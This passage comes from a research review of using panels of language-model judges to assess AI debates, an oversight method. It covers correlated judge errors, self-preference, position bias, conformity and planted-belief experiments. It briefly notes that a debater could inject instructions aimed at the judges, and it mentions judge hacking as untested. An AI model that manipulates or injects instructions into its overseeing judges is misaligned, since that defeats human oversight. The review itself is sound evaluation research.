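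All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 290 of those, so about one unanimous verdict in eleven was wrong.

On the first dataset, the panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 67.5% for the average judge and 71.8% for the best one, Qwen3-32B. On the second, the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7%, and on the third the best judge beat it by 91.2% to 88.7%. If the judges had erred independently at the same individual rates, their majority would have been right on about 94% of items in the first dataset. Kohli tried to close that gap with better ways of combining the votes, including the Dawid-Skene method and weights based on each judge's true accuracy, but recovered at most 11% of it.

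Some of these shared errors may be differences of convention. On the items that all nine judges got wrong, 51% of the confusions came from calling something a contradiction when people hadn't, although contradictions made up only 16.5% of the correct labels. The models seem to share a lower threshold for calling something a contradiction than most people have, rather than to have made nine independent mistakes. Judges of debates could also share conventions, such as how much an unanswered argument should count. If they were scored against human verdicts, such a convention would count as an error whenever it changed the winner.

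### Hard items or shared blind spots

Judges can also fail together because some items are hard for everyone. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, found a median chance-corrected agreement of 0.498 between models across 27,842 items that many models had answered. Zinner fitted an item-response model, which uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate how hard each item is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. After that adjustment, the median remaining correlation was −0.018, which is practically zero. Zinner concludes that high raw agreement alone is not evidence of a hidden monoculture.

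This seems to contradict Kohli, who also adjusted for difficulty and found that it explained only 6.8% of the missing accuracy on the first dataset, or 13.5% with a finer adjustment. But the two define difficulty differently. Kohli counts an item as hard if the human annotators disagreed about it, while Zinner counts it as hard if models tend to get it wrong. If people find a question easy but nearly every model fails it, Kohli would call that a shared error, and Zinner's method would mostly attribute it to the item's difficulty.

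The panel's vote is wrong under either description, but Zinner's result matters for choosing a remedy. If a debate is hard for people and models alike, replacing one judge with another won't help much. If it is hard only for models, adding one human judge might help more than adding several models.

Zinner also ran a new test on ten models and found a small dependence between families that difficulty didn't explain (0.068, with an interval from 0.039 to 0.093). Which models failed together had almost nothing to do with who developed them. On an index where 0 is a chance match and 1 is a perfect one, the match between failure groups and developers was 0.012 in the old data and −0.071 in the new. So a panel with judges from five developers doesn't necessarily have five independent opinions. Family may still matter, though, as *DS@GT ARC at Touché* traced part of the agreement among debate judges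 to shared family.

One of Zinner's stress tests is more worrying for debates. Severe conflicts between instructions multiplied the rate at which models failed together by 4.3. Zinner doesn't claim that such conflicts are common in practice, but a debater who can slip instructions for the judges into a speech could create one.

### Eight models as peer reviewers

A conference paper resembles a debate speech more than an inference question does, because it is long and written to persuade. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei and colleagues (2026) had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. The panel included Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Qwen, GLM and Kimi models. The researchers compared the panel's reviews with what human reviewers and chairs had recorded at four stages: the first reviews, the authors'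 rebuttal, the reviewers' discussion and the area chair's decision.

Individually, the models agreed with a human reviewer's scores about as closely as another human did, and Kimi K3 agreed most closely. But all eight together predicted human ratings only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers would. Wei and colleagues found that the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers.

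A rough calculation shows that these two results are consistent. It assumes that each model is as accurate as each human and that human reviewers' errors correlate at 0.1. Eight models then match three humans if the models' errors correlate at 0.31, and 2.4 humans if they correlate at 0.40. If the human correlation is 0.2, the same matches require model correlations of 0.39 and 0.47. Kohli's average of 0.39, on a different task, falls within this range. A correlation of about 0.4 therefore seems a sensible assumption for a debate panel of different models until someone measures one. At that correlation, a panel of any size is worth at most 2.5 independent judges.

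Even with all eight reviews pooled, the models missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) points out that these figures do not count problems that only the models noticed, and that they rely on automated matching, which the researchers checked against human annotations. Human reviewers also overlook one another's points. Still, a vote among the eight models cannot recover a weakness that all of them missed.

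*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) gives a more specific example from 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Models from three providers all rated accepted papers above rejected ones. Human ratings also separated papers accepted as talks from those accepted as posters, but none of the models' ratings did. A debate panel could have the same weakness, judging lopsided debates reliably but failing as a group to separate two good debaters.

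When the reviewers read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. The shared errors persisted through the rebuttal, the discussion and the final decision. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including diversifying the models, pointing out the weaknesses they had missed and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

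In a separate experiment, nine models played the area chair and decided whether to accept each paper. According to Newsroom America, all nine contradicted the conference's real decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read reviews by models, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. In one case, all nine accepted a rejected paper after reading the models' reviews, while most of them rejected it after reading the human ones. The comparison somewhat favours the human reviews, because the real chairs had based their decisions on them. But it does show that an error in the reviews can mislead all nine judges, because they read only the reviews and don't assess the paper independently. A debate panel has the same problem if its final judge sees the other judges' summaries but not the transcript.

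### What pooling adds to the best judge

In *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026), six judges scored plans in which a model calls a series of software tools to meet a request. A program scored the same plans by fixed rules, such as whether they used the right tools in the right order. Each judge's result is a percentage showing how close its scores came to the program's. On the hardest requests, with no correct plan to compare against, the six judges' averaged scores reached 79.5%, while the best single judge, GPT-5.4, reached 79.8%. When the judges could see a correct plan, the panel reached 82.5%, again level with the best judge.

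The panel was about 0.9 points better than the average judge. It couldn't have been worse, because an average score is never further from the truth than the individual scores are on average. There was also little to gain, since the six judges' own averages were all within two points of one another.

Verma and colleagues attribute the common ceiling mainly to the difficulty of the task, but part of it came from the prompt. When no correct plan was available, the instructions told judges to start from full marks. Starting from half marks raised the average judge's performance on the hardest requests from 78.6% to 80.9%, with most of the gain on plans written by the two weakest models. A single average judge with the better prompt did better than six judges with the old one. Mixing models does not correct a fault in the prompt, and all six judges had read the same instructions and made the same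 kind of mistake. Agreement between judges was again weak evidence of accuracy. They gave identical scores 79.1% of the time with a correct plan and 92.6% of the time without one, although on the hardest requests their scores were, on average, further from the program's without it.

*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how a third judge affects the verdict. It tested how well AI systems answer questions about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each decided whether an answer contained a given claim from an expert's reference answer, and the majority verdict counted. Shaik and colleagues then removed one judge at a time. The remaining pairs reached the full panel's verdict on 78% to 89% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.58 to 0.77.

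Any two judges who agree decide the verdict of a panel of three, so a pair can differ from the panel only when its two judges disagree. The third judge therefore had the deciding vote on at least 11% to 22% of claims, depending on which judge was third. That is a lot of influence for a task that only requires finding a stated claim in an answer. Most of the disagreement involved Gemini, which seems to apply a stricter standard. The test doesn't show whether the deciding votes were right, because it compares the panel only with subsets of its own judges.

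In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues measured whether a judge is consistent. They showed judges pairs of answers to 650 questions, each pair in both orders, and counted how often swapping the order changed which answer the judge preferred. They also counted how many preferences would have to change to produce a coherent ranking, with no cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each question had six answers, which came from six different models in the easy set and from a single model in the hard set, so the hard set's answers were close in quality.

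| Panel | Answers | Best member's inconsistency | Panel's inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-235B | easy | 0.072 | 0.067 |
| The same | hard | 0.250 | 0.245 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 | easy | 0.133 | 0.116 |
| The same | hard | 0.415 | 0.400 |

Both panels beat their best member every time, a stronger result than the accuracy studies found, but the gains were smaller on the hard set, where a user would need them most. Consistency is also easier to improve than accuracy. A judge that always picks the longer answer never contradicts itself, so three judges that all favour longer answers would score very well on this test. Feng and colleagues report that more consistent models also tend to be more accurate, with rank correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9. That supports using the test to choose a judge, but it doesn't show that pooling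 improves a panel's accuracy by about as much as it improves its consistency.

### Favouring one's own family

Shared errors can look like favouritism. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) used the answers of each provider's most accurate model as the key for marking other models. These judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own provider, and underrated more accurate ones.

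A made-up example shows why. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of questions, and a weaker model is right on 60%, all of which the judge also gets right. Both are wrong on 20% of questions. If they give the same wrong answer to 60% of those, the judge marks another 12% as correct, and the weaker model scores 72% though its true accuracy is 60%. A stronger model that is right on 90%, including everything the judge gets right, scores 86%, because the judge wrongly marks down the 10% that only the stronger model gets right and wrongly accepts the 6% on which they share a mistake. A 60% rate of shared wrong answers is plausible, since Kohli cites that figure for some benchmarks, from Kim and colleagues' comparison of more than 350 models.

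This mechanism does not depend on the judge recognising a related model's writing, so removing names from a transcript, or even rewriting both sides in a neutral style, would not affect it. In a debate, a judge that shares a false belief with one debater will find that debater's case more plausible from the start. The other debater can try to correct the belief, an opportunity a model does not get when its answers are only marked.

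A judge can also favour its own output in particular. In *AgentJudgeBench*, GPT-5.4 both wrote and judged plans, and it showed no notable bias towards its own on three of the four criteria. On the order of the steps, however, Verma and colleagues report a self-bias of 0.172 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with at most 0.008 for plans by other models. They found this after the fact and call it a signal they can't rule out, which seems appropriately cautious for a result from one model on one criterion.

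A mixed panel can offset this kind of favouritism if its judges favour different debaters. Suppose two evenly matched debaters come from model families A and B. A judge from either family votes for the debater from its own family 65% of the time, an unrelated judge votes for each debater half the time, and the judges vote independently.

| Judges | Chance that debater A wins |
|---|---|
| One judge from family A | 65% |
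| One from A, one from B, one unrelated | 50% |
| One from A, two unrelated | 57.5% |
| Three judges from any families who all lean 65% towards A | 71.8% |

When each debater has one relative on the panel, the relatives' biases cancel, but whenever both vote for their own side, the third judge decides alone. When only one debater has a relative, the panel halves the bias but doesn't remove it. In the last row, all the judges lean the same way, perhaps because A writes in a style that judges from every family favour, and voting makes the bias worse. Averaging their scores would leave the bias unchanged.

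Shaik and colleagues' panel comes close to the balanced arrangement. They compared systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each system had exactly one judge from its own company among the three. The remaining bias is small if the judges favour their own companies' systems about equally, but it may not be if one judge does so much more than the others. The only way to know is to compare the scores each judge gives its own company's systems with the scores the other two give them.

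*LLM-REVal* (2025) describes a bias that such balancing would miss. It simulated a research process in which model agents wrote papers and other model agents reviewed them. The reviewers scored papers by models markedly higher than papers by people, a preference human annotators did not share. If all model families share this preference, a panel of eight models will be as biased as a single model. The bias may matter little when both debaters are models, because both benefit. It becomes serious when a person debates a model, or when one debater writes more like a typical model than the other.

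### When judges answer one another

Feng, Wang and colleagues also tested ChatEval with copies of one model as the judges. With Qwen3-4B, discussion raised inconsistency from 0.129 to 0.334 on the easy set and from 0.386 to 0.651 on the hard set. With the larger Qwen3-30B, inconsistency rose from 0.180 to 0.261 on the easy set but fell from 0.649 to 0.518 on the hard set. That improvement is doubtful, because in the paper's main comparison Qwen3-30B alone had an inconsistency of 0.413 on the hard set, which is lower than the 0.518 after discussion. Fewer rounds, different roles and simultaneous speeches did not make ChatEval as good as a single judge.

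The voting panels used different models, while the judges in the discussions were copies of the same model, so the experiment doesn't show whether voting itself works better than discussion. A fair comparison would have the same mixed panel vote in one condition and discuss in the other.

Ma and colleagues varied the models in *Judging with Many Minds*. One judge scores two answers, and a critic who is encouraged to disagree responds. The judge may then revise its scores, and the exchange runs for three rounds. The researchers repeated the process after making a change that shouldn't matter: swapping the order of the answers, padding one of them, or adding a claim that most people prefer one. For a fourth change, they told the judge to reason through the task before looking at the answers. They measured how often the verdict stayed the same.

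The judge's verdict stayed the same less often after a single exchange with a critic, for all four changes and every pairing of judge and critic. When DeepSeek-V3 judged alone, 82.1% of its verdicts on one benchmark stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped. This fell to 71.5% after one round with a copy of itself as critic, and was 71.7% after two more rounds. Using a critic from another model family did not reliably prevent the drop. The figure for a judge based on Qwen fell from 77.2% to 69.6% with a copy of itself as critic, to 75.4% with Llama-3.3-70B and to 59.4% with DeepSeek-V3.

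Ma and colleagues describe this as an amplification of bias, but their measure may not support that claim. Random changes in the verdict would also count as inconsistency, and a critic told to disagree is likely to cause them. To distinguish bias from random variation, one would need to run the identical prompt twice and see how often the verdict changes anyway, or check whether the changes favour one side, such as the padded answer. The distinction matters because voting over several such discussions would reduce random variation but not a real bias towards length.

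An arrangement in which the judges did not talk to each other did better. Several judges gave verdicts separately, and a final model, the meta-judge, read them and either picked one or wrote its own. Its consistency was usually within about 2% of a single judge's. With four judges, the order of the answers affected the verdict somewhat less. When GPT-4o-mini wrote its own verdict as meta-judge, consistency on one benchmark rose from 79.3% to 85.4%. With only two judges, the meta-judge tended to do worse than a single judge.

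The critic's own bias also mattered. Ma and colleagues used a method called PINE to alter a Qwen model's internals so that the order of the answers could not affect it. With this model as its critic, GPT-4o-mini kept the same verdict when the answers were swapped in 81.7% of cases after one round and 83.1% after three, compared with 79.3% when it judged alone. Adding the altered model to the meta-judge's pool made little difference, because the meta-judge did not favour its verdicts over the others.

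## Experiments on debates with a known right answer

The error correlations in the previous section were measured outside debates. To learn how often a panel judges debates correctly, an experimenter has to stage debates in which one side defends a true answer, hide from the judges which side that is, and count the correct verdicts. Most experiments of this kind use one judge per debate.

### Repeated votes in 2024

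In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, two copies of a model read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story, but a program marked which of the debaters' quotations appeared in it. GPT-4-Turbo judged each of 400 debates several times, at a temperature that made its replies vary, and the majority verdict counted. Voting raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points, which removed 19% of the errors, and three votes were enough for the full gain.

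Those two figures imply that GPT-4-Turbo alone was right about 79% of the time. A majority vote of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right 88.6% of the time, so repeated votes by one model achieved less than half of the possible gain. In a control condition called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was right half the time, while the judge asked questions. Repeated voting lowered accuracy in this condition by up to half a percentage point. A one-sided case that misleads a judge once will probably mislead it again.

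Pooling worked better for human judges. Twenty-one people judged 47 questions, with four to eight judgments per question in each format. Combining the judgments on each question, with more weight on confident ones, raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. A simple majority of five independent judges, each right 88% of the time, would be right 98.6% of the time, so these judges' mistakes seem to have overlapped little. The researchers leave open how much of the gain came from correcting judges' mistakes and how much from evening out weak performances by the honest debater.

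### A hundred claims and planted beliefs

Carro and colleagues tested panels much more fully. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life, exascale computing and supersonic aircraft. For each development, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it funded research into them and then decided they weren't viable. Each pair also belongs to a broader disagreement, in this case over whether anyone has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

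Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair. Each debater wrote three speeches of up to 100 words, at the same time as its opponent. Carro and colleagues prepared each debate in two versions, one with each side first, for a total of 200. They required each debater to argue from the broad belief that matched its statement. The debater defending the false statement about supersonic flight therefore had to deny that working supersonic aircraft existed ("You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist"), while its opponent pointed to Concorde.

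For the human part of the study, the researchers recruited 507 people online. Participants first said which broad belief they held, and the researchers dropped some at random where necessary to keep the numbers with right and wrong beliefs roughly equal. Participants then chose between the two specific statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again.

Eight models also served as judges, but they could already answer most of the questions correctly. Before reading any debate, the five proprietary models picked the true statement 85% to 93% of the time. To create judges that started out wrong, Carro and colleagues wrote a true or false broad belief into a judge's instructions and told it to answer from that perspective. The judge's first answer on the specific statements then matched that belief in 87% of cases.

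Each panel had three or seven judges, with a bare majority holding one belief (two against one or four against three). Each debate went to one panel in which most judges held the true belief and another in which most held the false one. The single-model panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The mixed panels drew their judges at random from Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

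### What people gained

Of the 92 people who judged a debate alone, 38 (41.3%) chose the true statement before it and 53 (57.6%) chose it afterwards. Nineteen people switched to the true statement and four switched away from it. In the consultancy condition, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% even though average confidence rose by 16 points. Debate helped most among people who had started with the wrong broad belief. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

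Carro and colleagues sorted people from three experiments into 72 groups of three after the fact, grouping those who had read the same debate. The voters never met or knew that they were voting. Voting weighted by confidence gave the highest accuracy of any method, rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Plain majority voting rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, which left a difference of two groups between the methods after the debate.

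The 19-point gain overstates the effect of voting. The 216 people in these groups improved by 13 points on average. Debate moved them from mostly wrong to mostly right, so a majority vote was wrong more often than individuals were before the debate and right more often after it.

A better test compares groups with individuals after the debate. In the three experiments that supplied the voters, 190 of 324 people (58.6%) were right at that point, so plain voting added about 4 points and weighted voting about 7. If three independent judges were each right 58.6% of the time, their majority would be right 62.8% of the time, which is almost exactly the accuracy of plain voting. But with only 72 groups, the standard error is nearly 6 points, so the data are also compatible with no gain.

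Discussion raised people's confidence without measurably improving their accuracy. In one experiment, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small online rooms for three to ten minutes. Eighty were right before the discussion and 79 after it, while their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1. In another, each of 105 people discussed the debate with two models, one arguing for each statement. The number who were right rose from 57 to 60, which is well within the variation expected by chance, and confidence again rose by 5 points.

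### What panels of models gained

The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts at each stage. These are the panel's verdicts for voting and forced consensus, and each judge's own verdicts for ordinary deliberation, in which judges exchanged reasons but didn't have to agree.

| Panel | Counted | Before debate | After debate | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 copies, majority vote | panel | 50.5 | 53.8 | – |
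| 7 copies, majority vote | panel | 52.5 | 56.3 | – |
| 3 copies, weighted vote | panel | 52.5 | 55.3 | – |
| 7 copies, weighted vote | panel | 63.1 | 62.1 | – |
| 3 copies, forced consensus | panel | 50.8 | 49.0 | 44.0 |
| 3 copies, deliberation | each judge | 51.1 | 50.5 | 50.0 |
| 7 copies, deliberation | each judge | 50.5 | 50.9 | 48.1 |
| 3 mixed judges, deliberation | each judge | 59.9 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
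| 7 mixed judges, deliberation | each judge | 61.3 | 58.3 | 64.3 |

The debate did not significantly improve the accuracy of either form of voting, and going from three judges to seven did not significantly change any method's final accuracy. During deliberation, accuracy changed significantly in only two cases, falling under forced consensus and rising in mixed panels of seven.

This experiment is weak evidence against voting by model judges, because its design could hardly have shown a benefit. With three copies, panels with a true-belief majority were right 95.5% of the time and panels with a false-belief majority 12.1% of the time, which averages to the overall 53.8%. The result depended mostly on which belief the experimenters gave the majority, and they gave each belief the majority equally often.

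The jury theorem also implies little gain from voting here. A single Claude Sonnet 4 judge was right after the debate 93.4% of the time when it held the true belief and 8.1% when it held the false one, or 50.8% overall. If such judges erred independently, majority votes would be right 51.4% of the time in panels of three and 52.5% in panels of seven, a gain of less than 2 points. The real panels did slightly better than this, perhaps because the prompts differed. The single judge's prompt included its answer from before the debate and an instruction to take that answer into account, while the voters' prompt referred only to the planted belief.

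The copies were probably also far from independent. Carro and colleagues ran the proprietary models at temperature 0, which makes a model give nearly the same answer each time it gets the same prompt. All copies with the same belief read the same prompt and debate. A panel of seven was therefore close to a panel of two judges, one with four votes and the other with three.

### Confidence and forced agreement

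Weighted voting by seven copies is only an apparent exception. It reached 62.1% accuracy, against 56.3% for a plain majority of the same judges, but it had already reached 63.1% before the judges read any of the debate. Because votes are weighted by confidence, a slightly more confident minority can win a four-to-three split. Weighting raised accuracy from 20.7% to 42.9% for panels with a false-belief majority and lowered it from 91.9% to 81.3% for panels with a true-belief majority.

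The weights helped on balance because judges with a true planted belief were a little more confident, presumably because the model itself knew the answer. Before the debate, single Sonnet judges had an average confidence of 86.6 with the true belief and 82.8 with the false one. This difference would be missing if the judges knew nothing about the topic.

Confidence otherwise followed the planted belief. Across the panels, judges were 10 points more confident when their answer matched the belief, compared with 3.5 points when it was correct. Judges with a false belief tended to be less confident when they answered correctly. In the same study, people's confidence was a better guide to whether they were right, so a rule for weighting votes by confidence that works for a human jury may not work for a jury of models.

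Of 386 panels, 189 had a correct majority after reading the debate, and 170 gave a correct verdict after three rounds of discussion under forced consensus. Nearly all of this net loss of 19 came from panels with a true-belief majority. However, Carro and colleagues scored panels that failed to agree as wrong, and there were about 16 of these. If most of those had leaned towards the right answer, deadlock rather than persuasion would explain most of the loss. Someone who needs a verdict would still get fewer correct ones by requiring unanimity, but could recover some by taking a vote when the judges can't agree.

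### Who changes their mind

The clearest result about deliberation is that judges move towards the majority. In panels of three copies of the same model, a judge in the minority after the debate changed its answer during deliberation 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for a judge in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%.

Deliberation undid the effect of the debate. Reading the debate had pushed these judges further towards their planted beliefs. Accuracy rose from 91.2% to 97.1% among judges with the true belief and fell from 10.9% to 3.9% among those with the false belief. Deliberation then lowered the first group's accuracy to 84.7% and raised the second group's to 15.3%. These changes almost cancel, so the average accuracy of the single-model panels hardly changed even though many individual judges switched sides.

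Conformity can help or hurt, depending on whether the minority judges who give in were wrong or right. Carro and colleagues compared how often minority judges with the true belief abandoned the right answer and how often those with the false belief adopted it.

| Panel | Gave up the right answer | Adopted the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 copies | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| 7 copies | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 mixed judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
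| 7 mixed judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In single-model panels, more judges switched away from the right answer than switched to it. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may have been more persuasive, or that judges committed more strongly to false beliefs. The evidence for either explanation is thin. In panels of three copies of one model, the difference between minority judges who started out right and those who started out wrong was not significant after correction for the number of tests. The data do establish that minority judges yield to the majority, and that in panels of seven, the balance between switches to the right answer and switches away from it was significantly better in mixed panels than in single-model ones. For panels of three, that comparison was inconclusive.

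Mixed panels may do better here because different models give different reasons, while copies of one model mostly repeat the same ones. But the mixed panels differed from the others in another way, which may explain much of the result.

### Models or personas

Every judge in a mixed panel also received a demographic persona with a disability status, religion, race, gender and political affiliation. Judges in the single-model panels had no personas, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the models from that of the personas.

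Other results suggest that the personas mattered. Before the debate, mixed panels were more accurate, at about 60% against 51%. When the same five models judged alone with planted beliefs but no personas, their accuracy before the debate averaged 52.1% and ranged from 50.3% to 53.8%, so the choice of models can't explain most of the difference. More likely, the persona drew the judge's attention away from the planted belief and weakened its effect.

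The panel averages imply that the mixed panels' head start came from judges with a false belief. Before the debate, these judges were right about 33% of the time in mixed panels of seven, but only 10% of the time in panels of seven copies. Judges with a true belief scored about 90% in both. A judge that holds a false belief weakly should be easier to persuade otherwise, so mixed panels' tendency to move towards the truth could reflect weaker false beliefs as well as a wider range of arguments.

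Giving the same model a persona can considerably change its accuracy as a judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had two copies of GPT-4o debate claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Both debaters could cite sources, and the judge could question them after each round. Without a persona, GPT-4o judged correctly 69.8% of the time. Its accuracy was 77.3% when it played one of the study's human participants, using that person's demographic details and beliefs about the pandemic, and 78.5% when the debaters also knew the persona.

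Those personas were much richer than the ones in the mixed panels. They included answers to questions about masks, vaccines and transmission. Rahman and colleagues had chosen claims close to those questions, so a persona could supply information as well as a point of view. The result still shows that comparing a mixed panel with personas to copies of one model without personas is not a fair test of mixing models.

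### The vote nobody counted

In mixed panels of seven, accuracy was 61.3% before the judges read the debate, fell to 58.3% after they read it, and rose to 64.3% after they discussed it in two more rounds, a net gain of 3 points. The initial fall was not significant. The 64.3% is the average accuracy of individual judges, not the accuracy of the panel's decision. Because five models filled seven seats, at least two judges in every panel shared a model with another judge.

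The obvious alternative is to take a majority vote without discussion. Carro and colleagues did not test this in mixed panels, but the data to do so exist because the judges gave individual verdicts before they deliberated. The published averages give a rough range for how accurate voting would be. After the debate, judges in mixed panels of seven were right about 93% of the time with a true belief and 24% with a false one. If judges who shared a belief always answered alike, a majority vote would be right 58% of the time, no better than the average judge. If all the judges erred independently, it would be right 72% of the time.

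Deliberation scored 64.3%, near the middle of that range, so a plain vote might have done better or worse. If the vote had scored near the top, the extra rounds of discussion would have taken more computation and given a worse result. A fair experiment would have panels vote before and after deliberation, keep the personas and planted beliefs the same, and vary only whether the judges run on one model or several.

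### Judges without planted beliefs

Anyone who wants a panel to judge debates in practice will not plant false beliefs in it. Without them, the proprietary models did as follows when judging alone:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |

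Only GPT-5.2's improvement was statistically significant. The choice of judge mattered more than the debate did. After reading the same arguments, the best and worst judges were 17 points apart.

Carro and colleagues did not combine these verdicts either. If the five models erred independently, their majority would be right 98.9% of the time. If their errors correlated at 0.4, roughly the figure found for other tasks in the previous section, a panel with their average accuracy would be right about 91% of the time under the beta-binomial model. That would be better than the average judge, at 88.3%, but worse than Gemini 3 Flash alone. As with Verga and colleagues' panel, however, nobody would know in advance to choose Gemini 3 Flash without an answer key.

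Three small open models were less accurate after reading the debates. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74.4% to 62.8%, Qwen2.5-7B from 68.2% to 58.6% and Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%, though only Gemma's drop was significant. Most of the drop came from the versions in which the false side appeared first. The models were much less accurate in that order even with a true belief planted.

| Judge with a true belief | True side first | False side first |
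|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.6% | 58.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 94.8% | 29.3% |
| Average of the three | 90.3% | 47.1% |
| Majority, if independent | 97.5% | 45.8% |

The models come from three developers, so they would usually count as a mixed panel, yet they all favour whichever side appears first. The last row, which is a calculation rather than an experimental result, shows that voting would widen the gap between the two orders from 43 points to 52. Showing every judge both orders would make this panel far more impartial than adding a model from a fourth developer would. Claude Sonnet 4 had no significant preference for either position.

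The direction and size of this bias are hard to predict from a model's name. In Rahman and colleagues' debates, where the sides spoke in turn, speaking order affected Qwen2.5-7B's judgments less than GPT-4o's. A panel's designer therefore has to measure position bias in the format the panel will judge.

### Adding people to the panel

Rahman and colleagues did not combine their judges' verdicts, but their figures can be used to estimate how often people and models are wrong about the same debates. Their 51 human judges, some with mainstream views on COVID-19 and some sceptical of them, were right in 70.1% of 448 sessions. Plain GPT-4o (69.8%) and Qwen2.5-7B (70.7%) were about as accurate.

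GPT-4o gave the same answer as the human judge 67.9% of the time. Independent judges with those accuracies would agree 58.0% of the time. The difference implies an error correlation of about 0.24, lower than the correlation of about 0.4 between different models on other tasks. The model judges saw reruns of the debates in which they asked the debaters their own questions, so their mistakes may differ from people's partly because they read different arguments.

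Giving GPT-4o a participant's persona did not make its verdicts much more like that person's. The two agreed 66.1% of the time, and because the persona had made the model more accurate, the implied correlation between their errors was only about 0.1. Such a judge is a poor substitute for the person, but it may be useful on a panel because it is often right where the person is wrong.

Lower correlation between judges' errors improves a panel's accuracy modestly. If three judges are each right 70% of the time, the beta-binomial model gives their majority vote an accuracy of about 72% when every pair's errors correlate at 0.4, and about 74% when they correlate at 0.24. Carro and colleagues' experiment had one person and two models hold a discussion rather than vote jointly, and the models were a poor source of correction. Models with a true planted belief went from 83.7% to 98.8% correct after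 the debate, then fell to 88.4% after talking to the person and the opposing model.

These accuracies all come from debates that are easier to judge than the ones oversight would eventually have to handle. The claims in both studies depend on facts and require no long chain of reasoning. Carro and colleagues did not have domain experts check the statements they wrote. Their debaters also defended fixed statements and were not trained against the judges, so the experiment did not test how well panels resist judge hacking.

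## Comparisons with people who rated the same debates

When a debate has no known correct answer, researchers can judge a panel by how well its verdicts match those of people who read or heard the same speeches. But people disagree about who won, which limits how closely any panel can match them.

### How often people agree

In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) set Meta's Llama 3.1 405B against 20 experienced human debaters in 100 debates of six turns each. Five people independently judged each anonymised debate, named a winner and scored 11 qualities from 0 to 100. The model's win rate was 51.2%, presumably 256 of the 500 individual votes, since 51.2% of 100 debates isn't a whole number. The model generally scored higher than the human debaters on clarity, confidence and formality, and about the same on convincingness, evidence and originality. The raters'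 own opinions on the motion also tended to move towards the side they had named as the winner.

A win rate near 50% doesn't show how much the raters agreed, because it could come from raters who were nearly unanimous about each debate or from raters who guessed at random. De Wynter and Yuan (2025) measured agreement directly in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*. Five professional annotators read 51 debates, most of them between a person and a model. On questions about individual arguments, such as whether the reasons supported the claim, their weighted kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance that gives partial credit for near misses) was 0.86. On who had won, it was only 0.41. The human verdicts were 39% for one player, 37% for the other and 24% draws, so a kappa of 0.41 means that two annotators named the same result in roughly 61% of debates. When three groups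 of five people listened to audio versions, the kappa between groups was 0.31.

People agree more when the debaters differ more in skill. In a test of a debating system in *R-Debater* (2025), 20 members of a university debate association chose the best of four statements, and 76% of their choices went to the same system. A judge that always named that system would match 76% of their choices without reading the statements.

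Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?*, had three experienced judges of Chinese competitive debate vote on 200 debates. Agreement among them was 73%, counting ties as agreement. This gives a rough limit on how often a panel of models could agree with a human judge. If every debate has two possible results and 84% of judges would pick the more popular one, two judges agree 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of the time, and a panel that always picked the popular result would agree with a judge 84% of the time. If judges are instead unanimous about some debates and evenly split on the rest, the best possible panel agrees with a judge only 73% of the time. The limit is therefore somewhere between 73% and 84%. A panel that agrees with people slightly more than they agree with one another may just be less erratic than one person.

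### Replacing one rater with a model

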